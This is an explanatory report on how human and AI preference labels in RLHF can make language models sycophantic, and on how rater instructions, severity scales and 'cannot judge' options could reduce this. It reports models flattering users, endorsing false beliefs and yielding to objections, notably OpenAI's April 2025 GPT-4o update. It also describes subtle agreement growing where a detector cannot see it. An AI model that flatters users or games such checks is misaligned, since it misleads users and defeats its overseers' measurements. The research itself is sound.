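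Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may choose the answer that seems more supportive or saves the user's face, or they may share the user's misconception, which the researchers expect to be more likely when raters write their own prompts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it scored answers with already trained reward models and didn't examine the raters.

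### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)).

In the two-answer example, λ is (1/3) · ln 3.375, or about 0.41, which cancels the reward advantage of agreement. The trained model then agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy but does not remove the sycophancy already in the starting model.

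Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

The penalty requires a detector to determine whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Both can be difficult, because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one through selective framing while sounding neutral. If the detector classifies a true belief as false, the penalty discourages the model from agreeing with a user who is right.

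Training can also increase the kinds of agreement that the detector misses. Suppose half of the agreeing answers in the example are blunt and half are subtle, and the detector recognises only the blunt ones. With the same penalty, blunt agreement falls from 15% to 11% of all answers, but subtle agreement rises from 15% to 37%, so the model ends up agreeing 48% of the time. The alternative is to change the reward model itself, but Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy in reward models is hard to correct with simple methods.

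### Agreement with users who are right

The account so far assumes that the user is wrong. In ordinary conversations, users are often right, and then a good answer agrees with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, separated these cases in three sets of human preferences:

- HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request
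- Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by visitors to the Arena website
- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers.

An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The study's margin is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two rows of the table use the same calculation for inappropriate agreement (validating something the answer should have questioned) and wrongful correction (challenging a user who is right). All figures are in percentage points.

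| Preferred answers compared with the others | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable, all conversations | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| More agreeable, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| More agreeable, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| More agreeable, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
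| Wrongful correction | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Overall, raters slightly preferred more agreeable answers. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 55% of the time, counting ties as half a win, which fits the small effect Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset. The margin was often largest where agreement was warranted, as with valid factual claims. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for answers that didn't wrongly correct the user was about twice as large as the preference for inappropriate agreement. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore intolerance of a real error, which is telling users they are wrong when they are right.

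For invalid moral claims, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may hold the belief at issue or resent having it challenged. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. The published figures cover any category with more than 100 comparisons, and chance alone could shift the margin by more than ten points in a category near that size.

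Some evidence suggests that dislike of correction matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found stronger preferences for agreement when users seemed closed to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, voters favoured agreement with valid claims by 21.8 points for these users and by 13.4 points for users who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism made invalid claims, voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. HH-RLHF raters, however, still favoured agreement with such claims by 6.7 points.

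These results all depend on the grader's judgement. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test items, but matched those of two other AI graders only moderately well on which of two answers was more agreeable. The overall margin was still positive in every dataset with all three graders.

Raters have no general preference for flattery that is both strong and consistent across datasets, so these results don't fit well with the simple account that raters like flattery and RLHF passes this on to the model. But a model could still learn to flatter from mostly sensible labels. Suppose 70% of users' claims are right, and raters add a point for agreeing with a right claim and deduct a point for agreeing with a wrong one. A reward model that can't tell which claims are right learns to add 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3) for agreeing with any claim.

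Low tolerance for errors can counteract this if raters penalise agreement with wrong claims. They would have to deduct 2.3 points for such agreement to cancel the general bonus. If they recognised only half of the wrong claims and rewarded agreement with the rest, they would have to deduct 5.7 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the mix of valid and invalid claims in a preference dataset and reweighting it before training. They did not train a model on these datasets' preference labels, so the labels' effect on a finished assistant remains an inference.

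### Sycophancy without a preference for agreement

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then replied with one of 11 user objections, such as "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 32% of the time afterwards.

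In about half of the data, the preferred answer always came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs, and none of the labels came from human raters. According to an AI judge, 5.9% of the preferred answers endorsed the user's view, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

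The sycophancy apparently came from the models that wrote the answers. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to resemble the source of the preferred answers and differ from the source of the rejected ones, and this seems to extend to habits that the answers don't visibly show. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered it to 0.6%.

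Researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Removing as many as 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, so the signal was apparently spread across the data.

These results don't affect Shapira and colleagues' formula for policy training, but they weaken the inference from a biased reward to biased raters. That inference assumes the reward model learns raters' preferences perfectly. OLMo 3's data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputed a fact, so the model's behaviour in such conversations depended on how it generalised from other examples. An increase in sycophancy after preference training is therefore weak evidence that anyone preferred sycophantic answers.

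Human votes could have the same side effect. Voters may prefer a larger model's answers because those answers are better informed, and a model trained on the votes may then also learn the larger model's tendency to give in. Blank and colleagues did not test this with human labels. They trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured a single form of sycophancy, so the mechanism may explain less in larger models or in ordinary conversation.

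### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial assistant involved ratings from ordinary users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had identified a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

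In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In a longer statement on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

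OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither statement describes an experiment that removed the thumbs data and kept the other changes. The thumbs data is a plausible cause, but its share of the effect is unknown. OpenAI said the signal is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. This is a problem for sycophancy because the user decides what went wrong and may reject a correct answer.

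Mistaken beliefs and dislike of correction could both have contributed. But much of the behaviour OpenAI described was emotional support and encouragement, which suggests that users also rewarded warmth. Warmth can harm accuracy even when no facts are in dispute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm reduced their accuracy and increased sycophancy. Asking users to be stricter about factual errors would do little to prevent friendly replies that encourage rash decisions.

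OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Such trials measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a trial that relies on their approval will count flattery as an improvement, just as the training did.

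Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were mainly about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. It promised to collect and use feedback in ways that gave heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not say how it would measure this or whether it would keep the thumbs reward.

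OpenAI also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. But it acknowledged that one form of personalisation, ChatGPT's memory of a user, sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with short profiles of fictional users. Placing the matching profile directly before a user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, without further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

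## Changing rater instructions and rating formats

Paid raters follow written instructions, so a developer can change how raters treat errors before a reward model learns from their choices. New instructions or a new rating form can change how many errors raters notice, how much they lower a reply's score for each one, how much credit they give for hedging, and how they score replies that decline to answer.

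### What developers have told raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that gave truthfulness less weight than the final evaluation did.

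InstructGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3, the model it was trained from. On tasks limited to a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it sometimes invented facts, overlooked false premises and gave long, hedged answers to simple questions.

Newer guidelines are much more detailed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons, which came from more than 6,400 raters. Raters score each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes for particular faults. They then record which answer is better and by how much, giving the most weight to overall helpfulness, followed by correctness.

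NVIDIA asks raters to weigh the overall impact of errors "rather than how many there are". Its example is a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. Raters should prefer the answer with two mistakes, because the user asked for the winner.

Raters should generally prefer an answer that points out a false premise, an ambiguity or the lack of a definite answer. A model is not penalised for declining because its knowledge is out of date, "as long as correctly explained", and there is a separate box for an "unwarranted refusal". Raters may check facts with a search engine but not with an AI model. They skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the labels provide little information about errors in some of the areas where errors do the most harm.

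Some projects ask raters for their personal taste instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset whose 3,603 raters were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". This instruction suits a dataset meant to capture differences between people, but it leaves each rater to decide how much an error matters.

### Stating how serious an error is

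A severity scale changes w, the approval a rater deducts for a noticed error. In the earlier carpet example, the rich answer would beat the thin one by 1.2 points if it contained no error. Suppose raters deduct 0.3 points for a misspelt product name and 3 points for a quantity that ruins the carpet. The rich answer then wins 71% of comparisons when it contains the misspelling and 14% when it contains the bad quantity. If raters deduct one point for either error, it wins 55% in both cases, so the reward model can't learn that one error is worse.

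NVIDIA's correctness scale makes some of these distinctions. A score of 4 requires an answer with no invented or misleading information, so even a minor invented detail limits the score to 3. A mostly wrong answer gets 2.

The form also has to record the difference, which is lost if raters only name the winner. Asking how much better the winner is preserves some of it. Strong preferences may also be more reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better, but 58.6% if slightly better. The group was small, and the study concerned how models use stored information about a user, not factual errors.

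Scores for single answers can be harder to apply consistently than comparisons. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), raters agreed on 57.3% of direct comparisons and 44.2% of single scores, although chance agreement may differ between the two formats. The researchers themselves had trouble deciding whether a message was "well tailored" or "very well tailored". A severity scale therefore needs worked examples like NVIDIA's football answers, because adjectives alone leave too much to the rater's judgement.

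### Scoring correctness apart from style

When raters score correctness and style separately, the developer can decide how much each one counts. Suppose a polished answer with an error gets 5 for style and 3 for correctness, and a clumsy but accurate one gets 3 for style and 5 for correctness. The two tie if both scores count equally, but the accurate answer wins 13 to 11 if correctness counts double.

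Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend scoring each quality separately because people judging an answer with both strengths and weaknesses tend to go by whichever quality stands out. If a developer needs one overall judgement, the researchers suggest stating which quality takes priority, for example "prioritize accuracy over fluency". Hosking and colleagues' experiment offers some support for separate checks, since crowdworkers who had just looked for errors gave quality scores that matched the errors more closely.

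Raters may not follow the priorities stated in their instructions. Wang and colleagues searched the short reasons raters gave for their preferences and found a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", in about 49.4% of them and one related to clarity in 49.5%, even though the guidelines rank correctness higher. In science and mathematics, correctness words were more common than clarity words (62.4% against 56.5%). Keyword counts miss many reasons, so they are only a rough guide to what raters cared about.

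A separate correctness score also doesn't help if the rater misses the error. Developers can have the answers checked for factual errors afterwards. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers in an existing preference dataset as factual or hallucinated, then used these marks to flip preference labels. This can correct labels where the rater chose an invented answer, but it also adds GPT-4o-mini's own factual mistakes to the labels.

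### Checking facts before choosing

Fact-checking raises the rate at which raters detect errors, and that rate can be low. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one of two long answers. Human raters called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the more accurate answer in 76.83% of the rest. If raters who missed the errors either guessed or declared a tie, these figures imply that raters noticed errors in only about 44% of all pairs.

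Checking facts takes time. The 29 professional raters in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, could use any tool to verify facts. Each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take one rater 250 working days. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison have a reason to skip the checks, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalise careful work.

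Developers differ on whether raters should use AI to check facts. NVIDIA forbids it, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let its raters consult search engines and leading language models under strict guidelines. AI can find errors that people miss, but Jain and colleagues found that wrong AI verdicts made people less accurate. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, reduces this risk by having raters record their own labels, preference and explanation before they see an AI's comparison of the two answers.

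Expert raters can also notice more errors, and they are less likely to mistake a correct answer for a wrong one. NVIDIA required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions and software engineering experience for code. Reward models trained on its data scored about 10 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than the best earlier models. However, NVIDIA also changed the prompts and answers, so the gain doesn't show how much the raters' expertise helped. Experts also need time to check answers. The medical professionals in Cecil and Freedman's study missed most errors, as the other annotators did.

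### Letting raters say they cannot judge

Raters who don't know which answer is right often judge by tone. Suppose raters know the facts for 40% of pairs and always choose the correct answer in those pairs. In the other 60%, they choose a confident wrong answer 60% of the time. The correct answer then wins 64% of all comparisons. If raters choose "cannot judge" for half of the pairs they don't understand, the correct answer wins 74% of the remaining comparisons. If they choose it for all of those pairs, the correct answer wins every remaining comparison, but the developer loses 60% of the labels.

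Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters an "I don't know" option and not penalising them for using it. They note that the pattern of answers in opinion surveys changes dramatically when people have this option. PrivacyAlign's form has an "Unsure/Flag for Review" button, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* discarded pairs on which an annotator could not decide.

The option helps only if raters recognise the limits of their knowledge, since someone who shares a misconception won't feel unsure. Discarding every uncertain pair also leaves the reward model with little evidence on difficult questions. A developer could send those pairs to an expert instead.

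Raters choose NVIDIA's "Neither response is valid" option when both answers are very bad, for instance when neither is correct. If even one rater chooses it, NVIDIA removes the pair, which keeps a bad answer from counting as a winner. But this also removes many pairs in which both answers are wrong and only one admits doubt. The reward model needs such pairs to learn that an unflagged error is worse than one the answer admits might be wrong.

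### Credit for a warranted warning

A model benefits from hedging only if raters are more lenient towards a wrong answer that carries a warning. NVIDIA's rule on uncertainty covers questions without a definite answer. A question about the year a railway station opened has a definite answer, so the rule gives raters no reason to credit a model that admits it isn't sure.

A minor rule in the same guidelines could even discourage hedging. Raters are supposed to slightly prefer the shorter answer when two seem tied. If the answers differ only in a hedge and the rater sees no value in it, the rater should slightly prefer the answer without the hedge because it is shorter.

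Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations, followed a rule that classed a false claim presented as fact as a hallucination, but a wrong answer that expressed doubt as an ordinary error. Two annotators who had the verified answers in front of them agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.94 for each of 17 models. People can evidently apply such a rule consistently when they know the right answer, but a rater who hasn't checked the answer can't tell whether the doubt was warranted.

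If raters reward every expression of doubt, a model can score well by adding the same caveat to all its answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) guards against this with an honesty scale that rates how well an answer's confidence matches its correctness. An answer that identifies the doubtful detail scores higher than one that is vaguely unsure.

Instructions can also discourage guessing by raising the score for declining to answer, which people otherwise rate very low. NVIDIA waives the penalty for declining when a model explains that it lacks recent knowledge. A developer could extend this to any fact the model doesn't know, while still penalising refusals of questions it could have answered.

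### Training raters and rewording the question

Raters may read an instruction and still not apply it. In the simulated driving experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training the raters worked better than rewording the question. The trained groups learned to calculate the quantity they were supposed to judge by, saw a worked example and practised with feedback. Their choices moved significantly towards the intended standard, although each group had only ten people.

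For other participants, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The outcomes question had a small but significant effect on choices, while the decision-making question had no significant effect. In a less predictable version of the task, a question intended to promote one standard moved people significantly towards another. Developers who reword a question therefore need to test how raters interpret it.

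Showing people information can change their choices even when no one tells them to use it. When the researchers showed a score beside each stretch of driving, people's choices followed that score more closely. A rating form could similarly show how many errors a fact-checker had found in each answer. Raters might then notice more errors and give them more weight, though the driving experiments did not involve written answers.

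Training can also overload people. Participants who learned the harder standard and then judged an unfamiliar game showed no significant effect of the training. They reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned the easier standard. Long guidelines with many exceptions could overload raters too. For the vaccine messages, the researchers kept training short, with nine practice examples and explanations of the right choices, then invited only the best-scoring 8% of workers to the next round.

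### Raters who write their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and policies when the people who write the prompts also label the answers. A separate rater is less likely to share the prompt writer's misconception.

An experiment could test this by keeping the prompts and answers the same and changing only the raters:

1. Ask people to write questions on subjects with common misconceptions, and record what they believe.
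2. For each question that contains a false belief, generate answers that agree with it and answers that correct it.
3. Have the author choose between them, then give the same pairs to separate raters, some of whom share the belief.
4. Calculate the mixed-pair bias statistic B, the average log-odds of preferring agreement, for each group.
5. Train a reward model and a policy on each group's labels, and compare how often the policies endorse false beliefs.

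If authors and separate raters with the same belief favour agreement equally, the shared belief is enough to explain the bias. If authors favour it more, they probably also dislike being corrected. Reliably detecting a difference between 55% and 50% would take about 1,600 independent comparisons per group, and more if each person judged many pairs.

The existing Community Alignment data allow a rougher test. Raters first judged answers to prompts they had been given and then answers to their own. The same people rated both halves, but the prompts differ, and everyone judged their own prompts last. Having new raters judge the second half would remove both problems. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used a similar design to study style. People rated their own conversations with a chatbot, and outsiders then rated the same conversations as if they had been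 the users.

Having someone other than a question's author rate the answer has a drawback, because the author knows best what the question was meant to find out. The team behind Microsoft's search engine Bing evaluates other labellers against a reference set that comes largely from people judging their own searches. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes these labels as very reliable, and they can reveal mistakes by outside judges. A developer could ask the question's author whether an answer was useful and someone else whether it was true.

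### How the wording of criteria reaches the model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that well-meant criteria can increase sycophancy, in an experiment that used an AI judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 appealing values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that suppressed it by prioritising its opposite.

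The researchers didn't mention sycophancy in their request to Claude, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position.

The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with each of the 40 rubrics. They measured how often each copy agreed with users when it should have questioned or corrected them. The average rate was 39.88% with the emphasising rubrics, 36.93% with the suppressing ones and 37.89% with a neutral judge. The emphasising rubric produced a higher rate than the suppressing one for all 20 values. The average gap between the two types of rubric grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000.

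The experiment shows that the wording of criteria can change a trained model's behaviour, but not how large the effect usually is. The researchers chose values because they were likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. They tested only one small model, and an AI also graded its answers. The suppressing rubrics lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral judge. A rule that directly penalises endorsing a false claim might reduce such agreement more than one that plays down supportiveness.

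Developers can use similar wording for human raters and AI judges, though humans may interpret the criteria less literally. NVIDIA trained a reward model that reasons before it scores, and its prompt includes a condensed version of NVIDIA's scoring guidelines and an instruction to be "as strict as possible". If that instruction only lowers every score by the same amount, it won't change which of two answers scores higher, just as a human rater's general dislike of AI wouldn't.

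### What better instructions leave unsolved

Developers often check label quality by measuring how well raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may develop the same bias. They would still agree with each other, and collecting more labels under those conditions would not remove the bias. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis and offers a way to audit it, but doesn't report a measured effect.

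Their main concern is the emotional tone that distressed raters might reward, but the argument also applies to errors. Suppose raters notice 60% of errors when they are fresh and 20% when they are tired, and produce half their labels in each state. The reward model then learns from labels made by raters who noticed 40% of errors on average, however many raters the developer hires. Developers could detect the problem by having raters repeat some comparisons at the start and end of a shift. Outside researchers usually can't look for it in existing datasets, which rarely record workload or breaks.

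In NVIDIA's data, raters from one contractor, Scale AI, often expressed clear preferences, while those from another, Translated, more often called one answer only slightly better. Agreement scores would not reveal this difference, because agreement was high in both groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their raters differently or that Translated's multilingual prompts were easier. NVIDIA had removed outlying ratings and pairs with strong disagreement, which makes the remaining labels look more consistent.

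Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. For four pairs per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 reported none of the four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

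The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember what they had picked. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. But it shows that people can write a plausible explanation for a label they never gave, so an explanation alone can't confirm that a label is right.

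The usual test of a reward model may not reveal faulty labels either. When the researcher swapped 10% of the labels at random, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors in close comparisons do the most damage. Swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23% when the 30% with the largest gaps were swapped. Clear instructions are therefore especially important when raters find it hard to choose between two responses.

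Repeating some comparisons can identify raters who choose at random. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. In a set of harm ratings, excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who always mistakes confidence for accuracy will pass this test, because they will make the same mistake when a comparison is repeated.

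Ordinary users don't follow any rating instructions. A developer can reword the question beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or ask for a reason after a thumbs down, but few users will look up facts before they click. Their ratings are therefore better evidence of whether an answer was clear and useful than of whether it was true.

### A sample instruction

The following instruction shows how these corrections could work together for a factual question. It doesn't come from any developer's guidelines, and the scores are invented.

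> Look up the answer before you score. Give a correct answer 1 point, or 0.8 if it includes an unnecessary warning. Give 0 to a reply that declines to answer and explains why. Give a wrong answer −3, or −1 if it marks the wrong detail as uncertain. A general reminder to check the facts does not reduce the penalty. If you cannot establish the right answer, choose "cannot judge".

Suppose a user asks when a station opened, and the right answer is 1868. The table compares the scores given by two raters, one who checks the year and one who ignores the instruction and believes whatever year the model gives.

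| Reply | Rater checks | Rater believes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1868. | 1 | 1 |
| I think it opened in 1868, but I'm not sure of the year. | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| I don't know, because I have no reliable record of the opening. | 0 | 0 |
| I think it opened in 1874, but I'm not sure of the year. | −1 | 0.8 |
| It opened in 1874. | −3 | 1 |

A rater who doesn't look up the year gives a confident wrong answer full marks, so the penalties work only if raters check it or admit that they cannot judge. If they always check, the scores match those in the earlier station example, so the model's best choice among declining, hedging and answering plainly depends on how likely its guess is to be right.

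Under this instruction, an empty caveat, such as a reminder to check the facts, lowers the score of every correct answer by 0.2 points and doesn't raise the score of a wrong one.

Specific warnings could still become too common. If the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones on a topic, and more than about 9% of the answers are wrong, these scores would lead the policy to hedge every answer on that topic, including those it could safely state as fact.

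Comparisons alone would not preserve the sizes of these penalties. If all raters followed the instruction, they would put the five replies in the same order. The reward model could learn that order, but not that a warning raises the score of a wrong answer by 2 points and lowers the score of a correct one by only 0.2. Those amounts determine when the model should hedge or decline, so the developer would need to collect numerical scores.
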